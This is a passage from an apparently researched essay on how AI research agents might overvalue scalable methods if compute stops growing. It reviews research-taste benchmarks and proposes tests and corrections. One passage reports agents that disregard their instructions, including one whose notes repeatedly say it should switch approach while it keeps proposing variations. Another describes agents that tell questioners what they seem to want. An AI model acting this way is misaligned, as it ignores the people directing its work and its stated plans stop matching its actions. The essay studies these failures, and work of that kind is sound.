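About 90 percent of the ideas introduced a method that wasn't in the starting papers, but only 10.5 percent introduced a new research question. If the same is true of machine-learning research, an agent that started from scaling-era papers would propose many new techniques but keep the papers' assumptions about compute. This is a guess, because the study's computer-science areas include radio networks and error-correcting codes but not the scaling of language models. Four of the five models were also fairly small, though the strongest, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest set of ideas.

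These studies show that agents stick to familiar papers, tools and recent successes, which an agent could do without any view about compute. No agent in them was told that compute had stopped growing, or asked to choose between a method that scales and a trick that works better now.

### Which way would the bias point?

A model that knows about the plateau might give good advice. It has very probably read Sutton's essay, including its premise about compute, and could reason that the case for waiting no longer holds. The agent that returned to a single attention head changed its mind on a much less familiar question. If knowing about the plateau is enough, the remedy would be to state the facts about compute in the instructions.

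But agents don't reliably act on what they have been told, or even on what they say themselves. Late in the Safdar and Saadeldin project, the agent found a change that raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 percent, in a model with a fifth more parameters. Its next five ideas were variations on that change, and all failed. During this stretch, the agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it was stuck and should switch to something fundamentally different, but then proposed another variation. The agents in the Kirgis study also disregarded instructions about how long to explore. Similarly, an agent told at the start of a week-long project that compute has plateaued could easily stop taking that into account.

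Agents trained on short experiments might instead favor small tricks too much, even under a plateau, because full runs could still be far larger than the tests. Suppose that short runs use a thousandth of the compute of a full run, and that a trick outperforms the scalable method S only below a tenth of a full run's compute. If the exponents are 0.05 and 0.06 as before, the trick's reducible loss is 4.5 percent lower than that of S in the short test, so it earns the higher reward. At full size, its reducible loss is 2.3 percent higher, and S could match it with 68 percent of the compute.

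Different models could also err in different directions. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) tests models on picking the research direction that a paper's authors chose. One question describes a system much like that of Si and colleagues, which could run more than 90 percent of its ideas but had trouble with complex ones. Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that running ideas was a solved problem and chose to change the training objective. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, identified the trouble with complex ideas as the main limit and chose to improve the part that runs them, which was also the authors' choice. A single example is weak evidence about either model, but it shows how the same results can lead to different plans.

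One system could have both biases. A model might learn from text and citations to warn against clever tricks when asked for advice, but learn from the rewards of short experiments to choose them when it runs a project. A lab that only asked for the model's opinion would then be wrong about which way its research choices are biased.

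## How could such a bias be detected and corrected?

To find the direction of an agent's bias, a lab would have to compare its research choices with the right ones, which depend on how much compute will be available. The main tests of research judgment don't vary future compute. They score models against what researchers later published or against the results of small experiments, so a model could score well and still give bad advice if compute stopped growing.

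### What existing tests reward

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals based on it. They then compared the proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026. One score measures whether proposals and papers cite the same work. The other measures whether their ideas match. A judge model splits each document into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and counts how many parts of each human paper a proposal matches. Even human papers rarely match each other closely, so the human level is the rate at which they do. The models reached about 26 percent of that level on citations and 18 percent on ideas.

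A low score could mean that the ideas are bad or only that they are unusual. To tell which, eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them human papers, without knowing which were human. On a 100-point scale for expected success, proposals that resembled no 2026 paper averaged 47, and human papers that resembled no proposal averaged 72. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models lack research taste, rather than having a different taste. That may well be right for 2026, but the reviewers presumably expected compute to keep growing, as the people who wrote the papers did, so they could have marked down an idea that would be worthwhile only if compute stopped growing.

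*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on research decisions instead of proposals. In each of its 500 tasks, a model has to answer from papers published before a cutoff in late 2025. A task might be to forecast which direction will gain momentum, identify a bottleneck, rank research plans or choose a venue for a project. Without the papers, four models scored 0.59 to 0.63 out of 1 for agreement with later research. The best of three agent systems raised these scores by only 0.01 to 0.07.

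Well-supported answers could still be wrong. In one planning task, an agent's answer scored 0.89 for how well the evidence backed it but 0.20 for agreement with later research. The agent had ranked a line of work last because the tools were immature, while the reference answer made closing that gap in tools the top priority. So a lab can't rely on an agent's citations to judge its forecast.

Both benchmarks score models against later literature, which researchers wrote while compute was growing. Suppose the more scalable direction gained momentum in 80 percent of the forecasting tasks (an invented figure). A model that always picked it would be right 80 percent of the time without considering compute. If growth stopped and researchers kept their old habits for a few years, new editions of the forecasting benchmark would reward models that mistakenly favored the more scalable direction, as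 the researchers did.

Scoring by results avoids part of this problem. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. The models proposed 415 small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked them. Other AI agents then attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors judged the outcomes. A model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favorite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. However, the experiment the model had written down first was the favorite about as often as its top-ranked one.

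These experiments were too small to show whether a method's value changes with scale. Kanke excluded papers that need large training runs and allowed each experiment at most 45 minutes on one GPU. The auditors are also language models, so they could share the bias of the models they judge.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures taste by how much experimental compute a model needs to reach the same score as a human expert. A model that needs half as much as the expert has twice the expert's taste. By this measure, the taste of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The measure shows how efficiently a model gets a result on a fixed problem, but not whether its choice of method would change with the compute forecast.

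### Paired questions and a measure of sensitivity

A more direct test is to ask an agent the same question twice and change only the forecast. In both versions, the agent could choose between the hypothetical methods from earlier, the scalable S and the trick T, for a training run four years from now. Their loss curves cross at 169 times today's compute. In one version, the largest run grows fivefold a year, reaching 625 times today's size after four years, so S is better. In the other, a treaty caps the largest run at today's size for ten years, so T is better.

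With many such questions, the agent's sensitivity to the forecast is

sensitivity = (g − p) / (g\* − p\*)

where g is the share of questions on which the agent picks S under growth, and p is the share under a plateau. The starred terms are the shares on which S really is better, according to the curves. A sensitivity of 1 means that the agent changes its choices as much as the curves justify, and 0 means that the forecast makes no difference.

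Suppose the agent picks S in 82 of 100 growth questions and in 74 of 100 plateau questions. The difference is 0.08, and its standard error is

√(0.82 · 0.18/100 + 0.74 · 0.26/100) ≈ 0.058

The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.19, which includes zero, so the agent may not respond to the forecast at all. If the curves cross between the two scales in every question, the justified change is 1, and the test shows that the agent responds far too little. To detect a true difference of 0.08 reliably, the lab would need about 420 questions of each kind.

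That standard error assumes that the two sets of questions are separate. If the agent answers the same 100 questions under both forecasts, the lab can count how many answers changed in each direction. Eight changes from S to T and none from T to S would be good evidence of a response, since eight random changes would all go from S to T only once in 256 times. If 17 answers changed from S to T and 9 from T to S, the totals would still be 82 and 74, but the evidence would be weak.

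An agent that always picks S and one that always picks T both have a sensitivity of zero, so the score can't show the direction of the bias. The lab should also report how often the agent is wrong under each forecast. In the example, it is wrong 18 percent of the time under growth and 74 percent under a plateau, which suggests a bias toward S.

### Bias, belief or compliance

An agent may have a sensible reason to keep choosing S under a cap, since governments can lift caps. But with these curves, an agent aiming for the lowest expected loss in four years should choose S only if it thinks growth has at least an 85 percent chance of resuming immediately at its old pace. The lab can ask the agent for that probability. If it answers 30 percent and still picks S, its choice doesn't follow from its stated belief.

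A model trained before a plateau may also assume that compute is still growing because its information is old. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that the year a base model implicitly treats as the present closely tracks the end of its training data. If old information is the cause, telling the model the date and that compute has stopped growing should correct the assumption, whereas a bias would persist.

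An agent may also make the opposite mistake. When it reads "compute has stopped growing", it may guess that the questioner wants to hear about tricks and pick T regardless of the curves. Two extra questions help to distinguish this compliance from reasoning about the curves. In the first, compute is forecast to grow, but the run is next month at today's size, so T is better. In the second, compute is forecast to plateau, but S is better because it is already ahead at every size, as the Transformer was in Gundlach's comparison with the LSTM.

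| Agent | Growth, run in four years | Plateau, run in four years | Growth, run next month | Plateau, S ahead at every size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the curves | S | T | T | S |
| Expects growth to resume | S | S | T | S |
| Has a bias toward S | S | S | S | S |
| Complies with the prompt | S | T | S | T |

Real agents won't fit these rows exactly, so the lab would have to compare rates over many questions. It could also state the forecast less conspicuously, for example as a table of its planned compute for each year. Even then, the test covers only what an agent advises, and the agent might choose differently when running its own experiments.

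### Choices with a measured crossing point

Questions with invented curves test whether an agent can use a forecast, but in real research the agent isn't given the curves. A lab could instead use decisions for which researchers have measured the crossing point, such as whether to filter training data. In one of Mohri's experiments, the unfiltered pool overtook the filtered one after about ten passes. A tester could describe a much shorter run and a much longer one, and ask the agent whether to filter the data for each. Questions about the full web crawl could use the estimated crossing near 10^30 FLOP.

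The pattern of errors would show whether the agent has a bias or just lacks knowledge. Suppose it wrongly rejects the filter in 30 of 50 short runs and wrongly keeps it in 10 of 50 long ones. That would suggest it had learned "filters stop helping at scale" without learning at what scale. An agent that merely guessed would make about as many errors in short runs as in long ones.

However, an agent that has read Mohri's paper could score well by repeating its conclusion, even if it couldn't judge another trick. Testers could reduce this problem by removing the names and changing the pool sizes, or by using unpublished runs. They would also have to avoid runs close to the crossing, because ten passes is only an upper limit on where it lies.

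Few tricks have a crossing known well enough for such a test. Researchers disagree about whether the gain from the optimizer Muon shrinks with scale at all, so a question about it would have no agreed answer. A test built mostly on data filters might measure how an automated researcher judges filters rather than how it judges clever tricks in general.

### Simulated research worlds

An agent could answer all these questions correctly and still fail to notice a plateau while working. To test for that, researchers could build a simulation in which the agent chooses experiments and a program returns losses from known curves. The largest allowed run would grow for several rounds and then stop, without the agent being told.

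*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that could serve as a starting point, based on records of real training runs. An agent sees a list of runs and how much of its budget, mostly measured in FLOP, each result would use. It chooses which results to see, then submits a scaling law that predicts hidden, larger runs. Across 30 tasks, eight agent systems did about equally well when they could see every result, with median R² between 0.72 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When they had to use their budget to see results, the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57.

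The loss came from the agents' preference for cheap runs, which often couldn't show how results change with scale. In one task, an agent bought 78 results for 4.4 percent of the full price. It studied four groups of models closely, bought only two early results in each of 14 others, and assumed that the same exponent applied to all of them. Its R² was −10.8, and those 14 groups accounted for 96 percent of the squared error. A few larger runs would have tested the assumption.

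*SLDBench v2* scores agents only on runs larger than those they can access, so it never rewards an agent for recognizing that the current scale is the one that matters. To test whether an agent adjusts when compute stops growing, researchers would have to score it at the largest scale it can reach, and stop raising that scale partway through the test. Replaying results from completed runs would keep compute use low, because an agent could request 10^20 FLOP worth of results while using new compute only for its own reasoning.

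With the invented curves, the largest run might grow fivefold each round, from 1 to 25 times today's compute, and then stop growing. S would overtake T two rounds later if growth continued, but without that growth it never does, and an agent that keeps using S has a reducible loss 1.9 percent higher than it would with T.

The agent needs some time to notice that growth has stopped. Suppose it starts with a 5 percent chance that growth is about to stop for good, and that late chip deliveries make one round in five flat even while growth continues. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a lasting halt should rise to about 21 percent after one flat round, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. It is therefore reasonable for the agent to wait two rounds, but not ten.

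Even an agent that waits ten rounds before reacting might just be slow to notice any change. The researchers could check this with a mirrored world, in which compute stays flat for many rounds and then begins to grow. A slow agent would react late in both worlds, while one with a scaling-era bias would react late only when growth stops.

Simulated worlds could also mislead because their curves are cleaner than real results, and because an agent that recognizes an artificial task may behave differently in it. The results may also be very noisy. When Meng and colleagues ran each task three times, a system's R² switched between positive and negative on 20 to 47 percent of tasks, depending on the system. A lab would need to repeat a test many times before it could attribute a late reaction to bias.

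### Models trained on older text

These tests could show that an agent has a bias but not where it comes from. If it comes from the training text, models trained only on text from before the rules became popular should have less of it. Researchers already build such models, mainly to keep later knowledge out of forecasts and historical studies. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes several, including ChronoGPT, a series of yearly checkpoints from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds versions that can follow instructions. A researcher could give the paired questions to checkpoints from before and after Sutton's 2019 essay and see whether the preference for scalable methods grew.

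A weak model could be mistaken for an unbiased one because it might choose between S and T almost at random. This could happen with the larger date-limited models, which have very early cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7.24 billion parameters, and *Introducing talkie* presents one with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930. Talkie's developers suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but these models have read nothing about neural networks. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's correct answers to programming problems were all single lines or small changes to an example.

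*SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) offers a more uniform series, with one model for each year from 2013 to 2025, all with the same design and 149 million parameters. These models turn scientific text into numbers that represent its meaning and can't write a research plan. However, a researcher could use each one to build a judge that predicts citations, as Tong and colleagues did with a larger model, and compare how the yearly judges rate tricks and scalable methods.

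Gebhart and Funk note that later information can also leak in through the training text, the citation links, or the tokenizer, which may already treat a term that became common later as a single unit. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* warns that wrong publication dates can let in later text. To check for leaks, Tian and colleagues screened 5,000 model answers for names that first appeared after the cutoff, examined 117 candidates by hand, and found no leak.

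Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date can't remove the influence of growing compute. Computation had been getting cheaper for decades before Sutton's essay, so even a model with a 2015 cutoff would have learned about machine learning from work done while compute was growing. Comparing models with earlier and later cutoffs could show what changed as his essay spread, but other changes in the field over the same years would also affect the results.

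A more controlled experiment would train two copies of one modern model, one on essays that give Sutton's advice together with its premise about compute, and the other on the same essays without the premise. Any difference in sensitivity would then come from that change in the text.

### Telling the agent about compute

The simplest correction is to include the compute forecast in the instructions an agent gets at the start of a project. The forecast would give the size of the largest run the lab can do, how long that limit is likely to last, and how confident the lab is in these estimates. Nobody seems to have tested whether this corrects a scaling-era bias.

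Related evidence suggests that specific instructions help. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent shifted from changing settings to changing code, which they partly credit to a rule that it cite a paper for every hypothesis or declare the idea its own extrapolation. General background seems to help less. Zhong and colleagues gave some agents an overview of their field that listed the most common tasks and methods and their shares of recent papers. In 19 of 24 comparisons, these agents matched human citations worst of the four setups. A sentence about compute at the top of a long brief might likewise have little effect.

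A check at the moment of decision may work better. Tian and colleagues added a step between gathering evidence and answering. In forecasting tasks, for example, the agent had to check whether its evidence matched the question's scope and time horizon. Agreement with later research rose by a small amount, 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95 percent interval 0.015 to 0.040), and most of the gain came from answers that had been furthest from the reference decision. A similar check for compute, which is only a proposal, could make the agent write down the target scale, the scale of its evidence and its estimate of the crossing point before it chooses.

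### Recording scale and rechecking

Safdar and Saadeldin propose labeling every finding with the conditions under which the agent checked it, such as model size, dataset and training length. When those conditions change, the system would automatically recheck the most important findings. They haven't tested this, but they did use a simpler log, in which the agent recorded each experiment's motivation, sources, compute budget and result in a fixed format. When they briefly dropped the format to save tokens, the agent's decisions got worse.

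A plateau might not trigger the proposed recheck, because model size, data and training length could all stay the same while only the forecast changed. The log would therefore also need to record the forecast behind each decision. An entry might read: "We rejected this because it helps at 10^21 FLOP but should hurt performance above 10^25, which we expect to reach in 2028." If growth then stopped at 10^24 FLOP, the lab could search the log for tricks it had rejected only because it expected larger runs.

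That search would also limit how much compute the rechecking takes. The lab would start with the ideas whose estimated crossing lies between the old target scale and the new one, since the change in forecast affects those most. The estimates might be poor, so the lab would still have to test the ideas near the new target scale.

### Reserving budget for unfamiliar ideas

Records don't help with ideas that an agent never proposed. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest requiring the agent to try a mechanism new to the project every few experiments, however unlikely it thinks success is. They tried a weaker version in the last phase of their study, when the brief called for bold structural ideas and made the agent assess the novelty of each one, but this was the phase in which the agent got stuck on variations of its best result. Software that enforced this requirement might work better than a request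 in the brief, but they didn't test that.

Agents may also be poor at choosing which of their own ideas should get the reserve. In Kanke's experiments, models tended to write down obvious ideas first. When a model wrote down five experiments, the first was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61 percent of cases and the fifth in 35 percent. Models then ranked the experiments largely in the order they had written them, so a lab that ran only the top choice would rarely test the less obvious ones.

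Kanke proposes a study in which an agent divides a fixed budget among its own experiments and can revise the division after the first results. Researchers could also run the study twice, once with a forecast of compute growth and once with a forecast of a plateau, to see whether the agent spends its budget differently.

To correct a scaling-era bias, a lab could reserve part of its budget for ideas that the agent had rejected because they might not scale. This would probably be better than reserving it for anything unfamiliar, which would include many failures. In the blind review for *IdeaTaste*, AI proposals that resembled no human paper scored 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for those that resembled one. Unfamiliar ideas can also need far more compute than the lab will ever have.

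### Training on outcomes at fixed compute

Developers could also try to change the model's preferences by training it on experimental results, as Si and colleagues did with short experiments. Kanke also cites Vasu and colleagues (2025), who ran every candidate experiment to train a model that scores hypotheses. But a model won't learn to take compute into account unless its training data cover different amounts of compute.

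Each training example would have to state the target scale and give both methods the same compute. The same pair of methods would appear at several scales. With the invented curves, T is the right answer at 1, 10 and 100 times today's compute, and S at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 times. A model that ignored the scale could get at most half of these right. If all the examples came from a single scale, training could replace a fixed preference for S with a fixed preference for T.

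Recorded runs could supply some of the examples. The tasks in *SLDBench v2* contain 339,092 records, and reusing them requires no new training runs. But they cover only configurations that researchers have already tried, and a method can look better in old records because it was tuned more carefully. Developers would need new runs, with equal tuning for both methods, for the comparisons that matter most.

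Nobody seems to have trained a model in this way. If a developer did, it would have to repeat the paired questions with methods absent from the training data, because the model might have memorized the crossing point for each pair.
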